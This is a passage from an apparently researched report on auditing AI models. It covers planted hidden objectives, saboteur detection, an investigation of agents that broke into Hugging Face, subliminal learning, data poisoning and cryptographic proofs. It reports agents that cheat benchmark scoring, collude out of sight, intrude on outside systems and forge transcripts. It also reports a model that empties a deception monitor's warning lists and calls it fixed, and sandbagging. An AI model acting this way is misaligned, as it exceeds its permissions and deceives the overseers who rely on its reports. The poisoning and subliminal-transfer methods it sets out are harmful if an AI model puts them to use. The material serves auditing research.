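Anthropic also built an agent that writes and runs a test for a behaviour that a researcher names, such as flattery. In 88% of runs, these tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The 13% and 88% figures come from different models and tasks, but the gap between them suggests that the hard part of auditing for hidden behaviour is working out what to test for.

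### Fifty-six models with known secrets

Testing audits on one planted objective shows little about how well they would find others, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, with 14 different hidden behaviours among them. One model favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, another invents references on AI safety, and a third gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

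Each behaviour comes in four versions, because Sheshadri and colleagues taught it in two ways and then used two kinds of training to stop the models confessing. Half the models learned the behaviour from 3,000 example conversations mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and half from 40,000 invented documents reporting that evaluators had observed it. The milder training against confession only gave the models evasive replies to imitate, while the stricter training also penalised confessions.

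The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It investigated until it had written about 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right, so a successful audit could include nine wrong guesses, which would be a lot of false alarms in practice. The table gives the success rates over all 56 models for some of the tools.

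| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a second model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with prompts from a second model | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of the reply, with prompts from a second model | 51.6% |
| Reports from an automated red-teaming agent | 30.9% |
| Altering the activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

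The three best tools are all black-box, but two of them work partly by drawing out traces of the training data, so they conflict less with the result of the four-team game than it seems. Without the chat format, a language model continues a text, and one trained on documents about its own behaviour may write more of them. Continuing raw text succeeded in 83% to 87% of runs on the models trained on documents, and helped much less on the others. When the agent had the model that flatters Anthropic's staff write the user's messages, the model produced users who claimed to work there. The agent then compared the feedback the model gave people from different companies, and found the favouritism.

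An auditor who could read the training data would not need these indirect methods. A customer who can send only ordinary chat messages couldn't use them, even though that access would also count as "black-box".

Tools for inspecting the model's internals helped with some targets. They raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that were trained on documents and given the milder training against confession. When the models were given the stricter training, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone. The tools often found the right evidence, but the agent failed to use it. For example, one model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The tool detected features related to the format of test inputs and outputs, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding.

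Honesty steering, the last row of the table, made the audits worse. The steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on them. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may use all these tools better, and a person might too.

How the developer trained the model mattered as much as the tools. Averaged over all tools, audits succeeded 51.3% of the time on the kind of model that was easiest to audit and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from conversations and undergone the stricter training. On the hardest kind, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which kind a model with a naturally occurring fault would resemble.

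### Finding saboteurs among five models

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before it releases a model. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work and added two harmless versions. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations from about 700 instructions, and a researcher who normally reviews such audits then had two hours to sort the saboteurs from the harmless models.

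He classified all five models correctly, which would happen by guessing about one time in 32. He was more than 97% sure of each saboteur, and gave each harmless model less than a 50% chance of being a saboteur. Some of the evidence was blatant. One model, asked to repair a crashing program that monitors AI systems for deception, replaced the lists of warning signs with empty ones and reported that the program was fixed.

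Working alone, the automated agent identified only one of the three saboteurs. It nearly always described the sabotage correctly in its notes on individual conversations, but it left the sabotage out of its overall summaries, and the average scores barely reflected it. If 20 of 2,100 conversations score 10 for sabotage and the rest score 2, the average is 2.08, which is too close to 2 to stand out. The harmless models also misbehaved erratically, which made small differences even harder to see. The researcher found the saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

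The result is encouraging for the simplest case, in which the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide. Treutlein and colleagues expect that a model whose sabotage looked like honest mistakes would be much harder to catch. Sheshadri and colleagues note that in a separate game on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on tests, black-box access was not enough to identify the sandbagging models.

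### What access, data and computing power each buy

Auditing games usually give the auditor several resources together, which makes it hard to tell which ones mattered. Goyal and colleagues used three tasks and separately varied how much of the model the auditor sees, how many queries the auditor can make, and the size of the neural network that the auditor trains to do the audit.

In the first, the auditor estimates a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with a wide range of gaps. They then trained the auditing network on 1,155 of these classifiers and tested it on 253 others.

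In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes answers a query with the model's response to a different case. The auditor has to tell these answers from honest ones across 1,500 small classifiers.

The third uses four large language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Each had said whether statements were true, sometimes under instructions to deceive. The auditor sees the question and the reply but not the instructions, and has to decide whether the reply is a lie.

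For the last two tasks, Goyal and colleagues measured success by AUROC, the chance that the auditor finds a randomly chosen dishonest answer more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. For the fairness gap, they used the average error, where lower is better.

| Resource | Fairness gap | Manipulated answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| More access | error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | AUROC rises by about 0.19 in all | AUROC rises by 0.13 with the first hidden layer, then by 0.01 or less per layer |
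| More queries | error falls by 0.04 to 0.10 with larger auditing networks | helps up to about 100 queries per model | AUROC rises by 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them |
| Larger auditing network | error falls by 0.02 to 0.10 | rarely helps | AUROC rises by 0.035 at most |

The first column follows from the definition of a fairness gap as the difference between two groups' average outputs. A black-box auditor can observe those outputs and is mostly limited by how many there are. If an auditor sends 100 applications, half from each group, and the model approves about half of them, counting approvals gives the gap with a standard error of about 10 percentage points, whether or not the auditor can see the weights. With 10,000 applications, the standard error falls to 1 point.

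For manipulated answers, by contrast, an auditor who saw only the model's yes or no had an AUROC of about 0.50 however many queries it made, because a "yes" that belongs to another applicant looks like any other "yes". Access to the model's raw score added 0.08 to the AUROC on average, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the one nearest the input added 0.05. The layer nearest the input probably retains details of the case that later layers lose.

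Even then the average AUROC was only about 0.69. An auditor who had the model could do better by running the case again and comparing the answers. This works with a neural network's weights as well as with a kNN table, so for this check the auditor needs a copy of the model that can be trusted, but the model doesn't have to be readable.

When the auditor was detecting lies, access to one hidden layer made up for having far fewer transcripts. The auditor reached an AUROC of 0.92 with one hidden layer and 100 transcripts, compared with 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. With both the layer and the 3,000 transcripts, it reached 0.98. The value of access also depended on the model. The AUROC from the text of the replies alone was 0.91 on Google's Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral's model, so a rule about access that suits one model may be wrong for another.

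The lie detector did much worse on kinds of lies it had not seen in training. With full access and all the data, its average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one new kind, a model under pressure chooses a different answer from the one it gives in neutral conditions. The detector did no better than guessing on these lies for two of the language models. More training transcripts tended to make it slightly worse on new kinds of lies, probably because it learned more about the particular lies in its training data.

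The 0.98 result can't be assumed to hold for hidden objectives, mainly because Goyal and colleagues gave their auditor labelled examples of what it was looking for, which an auditor searching for an unknown fault would not have. They also did not test what access to the weights or the training data would add beyond internal activations.

### Whether black-box access is enough

The auditing games support Casper and colleagues' objection that black-box tests reveal only the failures someone thought to test for. Agents that could only chat with the model missed most of the planted behaviours, even when allowed ten guesses.

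The games don't show that examining a model's internals is a reliable remedy, though. In Sheshadri and colleagues' comparison, the best black-box tools beat every interpretability tool, and no tool helped much on the hardest models.

For questions about outcomes, Casper and colleagues go too far in calling black-box access insufficient. In *Auditing AI*, Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues consider it more than enough in many cases, and the fairness results support this view. (Sarah Cen also worked on the study with Goyal and Ho.) *Auditing AI* adds that someone contesting a decision may want to know how it was made, which outputs alone don't show. It also suggests limiting the number of queries, since unlimited queries could in theory let someone reconstruct the model. Such a limit would hurt the audits that need the most queries.

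One way around the limit is to choose queries more carefully. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) describes an auditor that learns only how a model treats different groups relative to each other. It chooses each query based on earlier answers, and it can estimate the gap between groups while several different models still fit all the answers it has seen, so the company's model stays largely confidential.

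Ajarra and Basu also allow for an owner who falsifies answers to hide a gap. Their method still works, with extra queries, as long as the owner corrupts each part of an answer with a probability below one half. An owner who lies more often than that defeats the method, and the auditor can't easily tell from outside whether this is happening. So black-box access can be enough for a fairness audit of a company that mostly answers honestly. If the company may be cheating systematically, the auditor needs deeper access or independent proof of which model produced the answers.

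### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they were looking for ways to cheat the benchmark's scoring.

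Goyal and colleagues point out that California's law on advanced AI did not require OpenAI to report the breach, because the law covers only narrowly defined critical incidents. OpenAI agreed to the only outside investigation. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits.

They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions:

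1. Which models took part?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason about it?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. How did they collaborate?
7. Did the benchmark itself contribute to the misbehaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last one. The agreement left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, how well the safeguards worked and whether OpenAI's planned remedies would help. OpenAI also set the investigation period, which ended on 13 July, although its agents continued to compromise the company's own systems after that date.

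Within those limits, the investigators had far more to read than most outside auditors. They received over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. On the first visit they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. After the investigators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied a broader set, chosen by whether an agent had used the message board. To check this set, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcripts in which agents had written them. They concluded that the agents in the set accounted for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity.

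But the investigators could not run the main model involved, which accounted for roughly 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model and that its own researchers could not use it either. So the investigators could read why an agent had joined the attack, but they could not change the circumstances to see whether it would join again.

Most transcripts were too long for three people to read, and they often ran to millions of tokens. The investigators had AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the analysis. The same model was behind the remaining 5% or so of the attackers. METR reports that these AI analysts made errors that went unnoticed for some time and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. The investigators saw no sign that the analysts had lied, but could not rule it out.

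The records also needed checking, because the agents had experimented with faking parts of their own transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts contained fakes. Those the investigators found were all small tests and easy to spot, but a successful forgery might have been harder to detect.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, except information about the scope and terms of the work. METR states that nothing important to its conclusions was removed, except where noted. It took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also admits that, while drafting and editing the report, it considered whether a difficult experience would discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, a concern for any auditor who needs the company's invitation to return.

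The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had earlier set out what a full investigation would need. The list includes running every model involved, reproducing the behaviour in similar situations and searching the training data for comparable incidents. Ideally, researchers would also remove parts of the training data to see the effect, which is a very large deletion test. The investigators at OpenAI had the transcripts and interviews from that list, so they could establish in detail what the agents did, but they could not establish what in training had caused it.

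### The faults nobody planted

An auditing game ends when someone finds the planted fault. In a real audit, nobody can confirm that the search is complete, and finding one hidden objective does not rule out another. Even the models built for these games had quirks nobody had planted, because Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove those of the original Llama model.

Suppose one model in ten has a serious hidden behaviour, and an audit detects 58% of such models, the best overall rate in the table above, without false alarms. If the audit finds nothing, the chance that the model has such a behaviour falls from 10% to about 4.5%. With the 22% success rate for the hardest kind of model, it falls only to about 8%. Both figures assume that real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, and they may not be. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training of the kind they used changes a small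 and readable part of a model's internal representations, while a fault that emerged over all of training might be more diffuse.

Any test of responses can miss rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves in one conversation in 10,000, then 2,100 randomly chosen conversations will miss it about 81% of the time. An automated auditor improves on this by choosing situations likely to provoke misbehaviour, but only those that it or its developers can think of. A model may also behave well because it recognises the test. Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge that a saboteur able to recognise their audit could pass it and still sabotage real work, and they did not test for this.

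Behaviour can also fit more than one objective. A model that keeps recommending bottled water might have absorbed advertisements, or it might produce whatever it has learned that a scoring program rates highly. Both explanations predict the same travel advice. Their predictions differ only in a situation where the scoring program would give bottled water a low rating, and an auditor who has thought of just one explanation has no reason to test that situation. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) proposes estimating a range of objectives that fit the observed behaviour and narrowing it with successive rounds of evidence. An auditor could then report which objectives remain possible instead of naming the most likely one, but the range can include only objectives that the method can represent.

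## Training data that looks harmless and changes a model's behaviour

Researchers have built thousands of training sets that change a model's behaviour even though the records in them look harmless. The argument for traceable models, however, assumes that an auditor who finds the responsible records can see what is wrong with them. That assumption is reasonable if the records describe the behaviour, as some did in the auditing games, or if a clerk left a zero off an applicant's income.

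### A preference passed on through numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues described the best-known case in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Their main experiment has three steps:

1. A language model, the teacher, gets an instruction such as "You love owls" and then an unrelated task, which is to continue lists of random-looking numbers.
2. The researchers discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
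3. They fine-tune a second copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists. The student never sees the instruction about owls.

The student then chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the original model did, according to *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026). Preferences also passed through computer code and worked solutions to maths problems. Earlier training had made one teacher broadly misaligned, meaning it behaved harmfully across many subjects. It passed this misalignment on through number lists, even after the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

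An auditor who perfectly traced the owl preference to its training data would find records like "654, 823, 571, 298, 436". Each record answers its prompt correctly and contains nothing objectionable.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about students that start from the same weights as their teacher. As Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, summarises it, a training step on any of the teacher's outputs either moves the student towards the teacher or at right angles to that direction. It never moves the student away. The reason is short enough to give here. Let Δ be the change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let *J* be the matrix of how fast each output rises with each weight. On any prompt, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about *J*Δ. A small training step that reduces the squared difference changes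 the student's weights by a multiple of *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The movement in the direction of Δ is proportional to

Δᵀ*J*ᵀ*J*Δ = |*J*Δ|²,

which is a square and can't be negative. The subject of the prompt doesn't enter into it.

An invented model has two weights, *u* and *v*, both starting at 0. Its answer to number prompts is *u* + *v*, and its liking for owls is *v*. The teacher and the student both start as copies of this model. Training the teacher to like owls raises *v* to 1, which also raises its number answer to 1. The student then learns to give the same number answer. Both weights contribute equally to that answer, so training raises each to 0.5, and the student ends up with half the teacher's liking for owls. If the student instead starts from a different base model, whose weights are also 0 but whose number answer is *u* − *v*, matching the teacher moves *u* to 0.5 and *v* to −0.5, so the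 student likes owls less than before.

Experiments with real models are consistent with this. The effect through number lists largely vanished when teacher and student came from different base models, though Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, found weak transfer between them. As Madl notes, the theorem doesn't predict how strong the effect will be. It also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, whereas the owl-loving teacher has the same weights as the student and differs only in its instructions.

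### What the student picks up

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, propose an explanation for cases where the teacher model gets its preference from an instruction. Telling the teacher to love cats shifts its internal activations in a roughly constant direction, and fine-tuning a student model on the numbers the teacher then writes gives the student a similar shift. When Blank and colleagues removed this direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, students hardly acquired the preference. When they undid the shift in a trained student, more than half of the effect disappeared. They also added the corresponding directions for various animals to the original model. The directions for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs didn't change its answers, and students didn't learn those preferences from numbers either.

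This would also explain why the base model matters. Two models represent a liking for cats by different directions, and the direction that helps predict one model's numbers helps little with the other's. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) also supports this explanation, reporting that the effect became stronger when random noise was added to the weights of the base model shared by teacher and student. If accidental connections in one set of weights link owls to certain numbers, an auditor can't learn to read the numbers as a code, because the code would differ from model to model.

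Researchers disagreed for some months about how fragile the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attributed the effect to LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The addition's rank limits how many independent directions the change can take. In their experiments, the effect was strongest at middle ranks and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights.

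Feng and colleagues found that this pattern came from using the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, for every rank. When they tuned the rate separately for each rank, the lowest ranks showed the strongest effect. With 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 addition named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, and a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also passed on the preference strongly, so the effect is not an artefact of LoRA. It does depend heavily on how the developer trains, so an auditor who approves a dataset after one test run has approved it only for that run's settings. Feng and colleagues conclude that audits of AI-written data should consider how the data will be used.

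Testing the finished student has a similar weakness. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a student on numbers generated by a teacher that loved wolves, using a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) that identified the student as ChatGPT. Under the same prompt, 97.9% of the student's answers about animals mentioned wolves, compared with 13.0% under no system prompt and 0.9% under one that identified it as Qwen. An auditor who left out the company's own system prompt could easily miss the preference.

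### Reading and filtering the records

The effect also occurs without lists of random numbers, which a cautious auditor might reject simply because they are unusual training data. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports it in eight other fine-tuning tasks, including summarisation, and Gisler and colleagues found it in ordinary prose. They told a teacher model to love dolphins and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on other subjects, such as software updates. A second model discarded any paraphrase that strayed from the original meaning. Students fine-tuned on the remaining paraphrases chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than students of a teacher with no such instruction. For eagles the difference was 11.1 points, and for owls it was too small to rule out chance.

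They then gave the dolphin-loving teacher insults to paraphrase, such as the statement that dolphins are "vicious bullies". The students still chose dolphins 18.1 points more often. Someone reading these records would expect them to have no effect or to make the students choose dolphins less often.

Removing suspicious words doesn't reliably help. Madl excluded a company's name from everything the student learned to predict, but the student's probability of producing the name still rose to 0.40 on average, because words with similar internal representations carried the preference. Scanning the finished student for unusually likely words can reveal this kind of trait. But the student acquired a tendency to agree with users through a different pathway in the network. That tendency reached about 63% of its strength in the teacher and went undetected in all four audits that Madl tried, in two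 families of models.

Comparing whole datasets works better in some cases. In a variant called phantom transfer, a biased teacher model answers ordinary questions, and software removes every answer that hints at the bias. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), the bias can then pass even between different families of models when the questions cover a broad range of subjects. Feng and colleagues note that people and AI judges can often detect subtle traces of the bias in such data.

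Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, looked for these traces by computer. They took the embedding of each answer and subtracted the embedding of an unbiased model's answer to the same question. They averaged these differences over the dataset and looked up the words closest to the average. For answers that GPT-4.1 had written with a bias towards the United Kingdom, these words included "telly", "bloke" and "Mum". The best version of the method identified topics with a Matthews correlation of 0.83 when it had an unbiased copy of the teacher for comparison, and 0.46 when it didn't. Every answer in their datasets was biased, so a bias in a small part of a dataset would probably be harder to find.

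The trace in these datasets is a property of the whole set and cannot be detected from any single answer. Attribution normally gives an auditor only the twenty most influential records for a disputed output. An auditor with only those records might therefore see less than one with the full dataset and no attribution.

Training data can carry a bias even if no biased model wrote any of it. Logit-linear selection starts from an existing collection of paired answers, with one answer in each pair marked as preferred. Researchers tell a model to love owls, then keep the pairs where this instruction makes the model more inclined to favour the preferred answer. Feng and colleagues used the method on collections that included posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Student models trained on the selected pairs picked up the owl preference, although the provenance of every record was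 sound and only the selection was biased.

Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, tested how well experts do when they read such data. They had programs search for small datasets, of about 150 questions and answers each, that read like ordinary fine-tuning data but still cause one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or encouraging drunk driving. The search produced 6,575 such datasets. One consists of everyday questions with no sign of distress, but a model fine-tuned on it responds to criticism with repetitive apologies.

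Twenty-one machine learning researchers then read some of the datasets and guessed which of the eight behaviours each would cause. Many datasets cause several, and any of these counted as correct, so random guessing would have been right half the time. The researchers were right 63% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 86%. The gap is partly due to the scoring, because the model often answered "resisting shutdown", which two thirds of the datasets cause. The model still did much better when only the intended behaviour counted, scoring 57% against 21% for the researchers and 12.5% for random guessing, so an auditor should probably have a model read the data too.

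The test was easier than a real audit in one respect, because participants chose from a list of eight behaviours. However, many of the effects were modest, and some did not recur when Ye and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the same data again. Unlike with the number lists, choosing a different base model offers little protection, since 72% of the datasets also worked on all five other models tested.

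Ye and colleagues cite a similar case in a commercial model. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on a dataset of business skills that turned out to make the model less honest. The problem was discovered after the model had been deployed, and Anthropic changed the training of the next version as a result.

These results show that the model that wrote or selected a record is a more important part of its provenance than it first seems. Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking this and testing the source model for undesirable traits. The test would have to be fairly broad, because Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that student models sometimes develop a preference similar but not identical to the teacher's.

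### Records that matter only together

In late 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a bird's name with one of 208 names from John James Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) that are no longer used. The model then behaved as if it were the 19th century, even on subjects unrelated to birds. The pattern appears only across the list, so deleting any single record would probably not change the behaviour, much as deleting one of eight approvals left the kNN loan approved.

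Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that the effect of such records can also depend on other, entirely clean records. In one experiment, they put the name Michael before each request answered with an outdated bird name, then added requests from Alice or James answered with bird names still in use. In a second experiment, a teacher model instructed to answer in German continued number lists for Michael, and the same model without that instruction continued lists for other users. The table shows how often the students displayed the trait in ordinary conversation when the user was called Michael.

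| Student | Trait | Michael's records alone | With clean records added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 19th-century persona | 8.1% (600 records) | 71.9% (20,000 added) |
| Qwen3-8B | answers in German | 0% (5,000 records) | 72.0% (100,000 added) |
| Gemma-3-4b | answers in German | 0% (5,000 records) | 98.7% (largest amount added) |

With other names, or none, the students almost never showed the trait. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean lists lead training to associate German with Michael's name. In his records, the name and the number task always occur together, so training on those records alone could associate German with the task, which doesn't come up in conversation. The clean lists show that the task alone doesn't go with German.

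Suppose one supplier delivers Michael's 5,000 lists and another delivers the 100,000 clean ones. A careful company could fine-tune a separate test model on each delivery, and both models would answer in English. Only a model trained on both deliveries answers in German. A deletion test on that model would also mislead the auditor, because removing the second supplier's lists and retraining stops the German answers and makes that supplier look responsible, although there is nothing wrong with its data. Influence estimates approximate the same deletion, so they could mislead an auditor in the same way.

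### A few hundred documents among millions

Sometimes the records responsible for a behaviour would look wrong to anyone who saw them, but they are hard to find. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, studied this for pre-training. Their paper, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that about 250 corrupted documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, while 100 were not. The number needed hardly depended on model size, although the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The planted behaviour was harmless, since the models just produced gibberish when a certain phrase appeared.

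For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. If the other documents were about as long, there were roughly 155 million of them. An auditor who read 10,000 at random would have a 1.6% chance of finding any of the corrupted ones. Attribution would narrow the search greatly, but it starts from an output, and an auditor who never uses the phrase has no strange output to trace.

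### Whether nearest neighbours escape

Plain kNN is not vulnerable to this form of subliminal learning. A stored record affects a decision only by voting, and it votes only on cases close to it. If the distance function is fixed, a corrupted record that changes a decision must therefore be among the neighbours, where an auditor can read it. Removing a record can also change a decision, but the removed record will not appear in any trace.

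Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, turned this into a guarantee. As with the deleted loan approvals, an attacker who wants to reverse a decision must add, remove or alter a number of records equal to at least half the margin. With a vote of 3,200 to 1,800, that is 700 records. An auditor who has only the possibly corrupted table can therefore say that the clean table would have given the same decision, unless at least 700 records differ between the two. The auditor doesn't need to identify any corrupted records.

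Jia and colleagues judged whole classifiers by certified accuracy, a share of test cases that a classifier is guaranteed to get right whatever the attacker does with a given number of training records. They compared nearest neighbours with two methods that train many separate models on different parts of the data and let them vote. A corrupted record can change several votes in those methods, but only one in nearest neighbours. In one variant of nearest neighbours, every record within a fixed distance votes. On MNIST, with 1,000 corrupted training images, this variant's certified accuracy was 22.9% and 40.8% higher than that of the other two methods.

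Part of this advantage came from considering test cases together, which raised certified accuracy by 15.1% in the same test. Suppose an attacker with three records could reverse either of two decisions, but not both. Calculating each case separately would count both decisions as lost, while calculating them together would count only one.

The guarantee covers fewer corrupted records when fewer neighbours vote. Jia and colleagues let 5,000 neighbours vote in their standard setting for kNN. A loan officer could read a list of five neighbours, but a kNN model that uses only five can withstand at most two corrupted records, even if the vote is unanimous. Smaller values of *k* gave better accuracy when nobody attacked, but the guarantee weakened faster as the number of corrupted records grew. A company may have to choose between using few enough neighbours for people to check by eye and using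 enough that a few bad records can't reverse a decision.

The proof also assumes that the distance between two records doesn't depend on the rest of the table, so it doesn't cover the bank that divided incomes by their range, or the Howso Engine as it stands. In both, a corrupted record could change the distances and so reverse decisions in which it had no vote. No margin is wide enough if a single supplier provides most of the table. That supplier could select genuine records to suit itself, as the researchers did with the owl preferences.

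With a learned embedding, the guarantee covers only the final vote. For their main tests, Jia and colleagues described each image by a fixed formula based on the directions of its edges, because someone might have poisoned a pre-trained network. When they instead used CLIP, a network pre-trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts, the certified accuracy of kNN on CIFAR-10 with 500 corrupted images rose by 43.0%. This result assumes that CLIP is clean. If it isn't, corrupted data in CLIP's training set can influence which images count as near without appearing among the neighbours.

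A company could limit the danger by putting text it doesn't trust in a datastore instead of in the network's training data, as SILO's developers did with copyrighted books. A list of numbers in the datastore could then affect an answer only if the system retrieved it, and the network would be unlikely to place the list near a question about animals. The network's training data would still need its own audit.

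## Proving that the audited model and data are the ones in use

An audit of a model's training data, or of a table of stored records, is worthless if the company gives the auditor a different version from the one it uses. A bank could show the auditor a clean table and use another to decide real applications. An auditor with full access to the bank's servers could compare the two, but companies rarely want to open their models and customer files to outsiders. Cryptographers have therefore developed ways to prove which model and data are in use without revealing either.

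### An insurer with a secret model

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurance company whose model approves or denies claims. An auditor wants to know whether the model is accurate enough, or whether it treats two groups alike, but the company wants to keep the model secret.

The company starts by making a cryptographic commitment to its model. It adds a long random number to the model file, uses a hash function to turn the combined file into a short string, and publishes the string. Nobody can work out the model from the string, and the company can't find a second model that gives the same string. It can commit to its training data in the same way.

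Next comes a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. The statement might be that the committed model gets at most 5% of the auditor's test claims wrong. To prove it, the company rewrites the model's calculations as equations that use only addition and multiplication. Qiu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *V3DB*, show how this works for a choice between two options. Suppose the insurer pays *x*₀ on an ordinary claim and *x*₁ on a suspicious one, and a secret number *b* is 1 if the model finds the claim suspicious. Two equations describe the payment *y*:

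*b*(*b* − 1) = 0

*y* = (1 − *b*)*x*₀ + *b* *x*₁

The first equation forces *b* to be 0 or 1, and the second picks the matching payment. A whole model may need millions of equations, but the verifier doesn't have to check them one by one. The company encodes its secret values in polynomials, so that the equations hold only if certain polynomials are identical. Two different polynomials of degree one million agree at most at a million points. If the verifier compares them at a point chosen at random from more than 10⁷⁵, a false proof has almost no chance of passing. Random masking keeps the values at that point from revealing anything about the model.

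Finally, the company has to show that later decisions come from the committed model. It sends each customer a proof that this model, given the customer's claim, produces the answer in the letter. If another model denied a claim that the committed model would have approved, the company can't produce a valid proof for the denial.

### What the proofs cost

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) presents software for running such audits, timed on an Apple workstation. For a small neural network with 7,800 parameters, trained on German credit applications, a 21-kilobyte proof of one decision took 0.74 seconds to make and 0.15 seconds to check. The decision itself took 6.7 millionths of a second, so proving it took about 100,000 times as long. At that speed, an insurer with 5,000 claims a day could still prove every decision in about an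 hour.

Proofs take longer for larger models, but those for five image classifiers with 0.4 to 3.5 million parameters all took just under eight seconds. This is because the software pads all five calculations to the same size. Even the largest of these classifiers has a tiny fraction of the parameters of a modern language model.

A company can save time by proving only a random sample of its decisions. Scaramuzza and colleagues measured the average time per decision for a logistic regression with 110 parameters:

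| Decisions with a proof | Average time per decision |
|---|---|
| None | 0.005 milliseconds |
| 1 in 100 | 5.7 milliseconds |
| 1 in 10 | 59 milliseconds |
| All | 607 milliseconds |

Sampling works well against frequent cheating. If the insurer uses a harsher model to deny 1% of its claims, an auditor who demands proofs for 300 random decisions has a 95% chance of picking at least one of those denials. The insurer must commit to all its answers before the auditor chooses the sample, or it could correct the chosen answers before proving them.

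*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes another way to save time, in which the company commits to the weights and every internal activation, and the verifier asks to see only some of them. Another is to use a processor that can attest which program it is running. In studies that Scaramuzza and colleagues cite, this at most roughly doubled the running time of image classifiers, but it requires the auditor to trust the chip's manufacturer.

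The proofs cover a rounded version of the model, with relative errors of up to 0.1%, so a claim very close to the cut-off could have a different result in the original. They also apply only to the committed model, which may not be the one in service. Scaramuzza and colleagues call this the deployment integrity gap and cite Volkswagen, whose cars ran differently during emissions tests. The company can close the gap by providing a proof with every decision. If it makes proofs only on request, the auditor also needs hardware attestation or a reliable log of what the company ran.

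### When a valid certificate means little

Luck and colleagues found that a certificate can be cryptographically sound and still mislead. They examined nine published schemes and judged six at least partly vulnerable. The usual weakness is the assumption that the company doesn't know the audit data when it settles on its model. Auditors often use public datasets, and many schemes don't specify when the company first sees the test cases. In one experiment, a model certified as over 99% accurate on the audit data was right on less than 30% of new cases from the same population.

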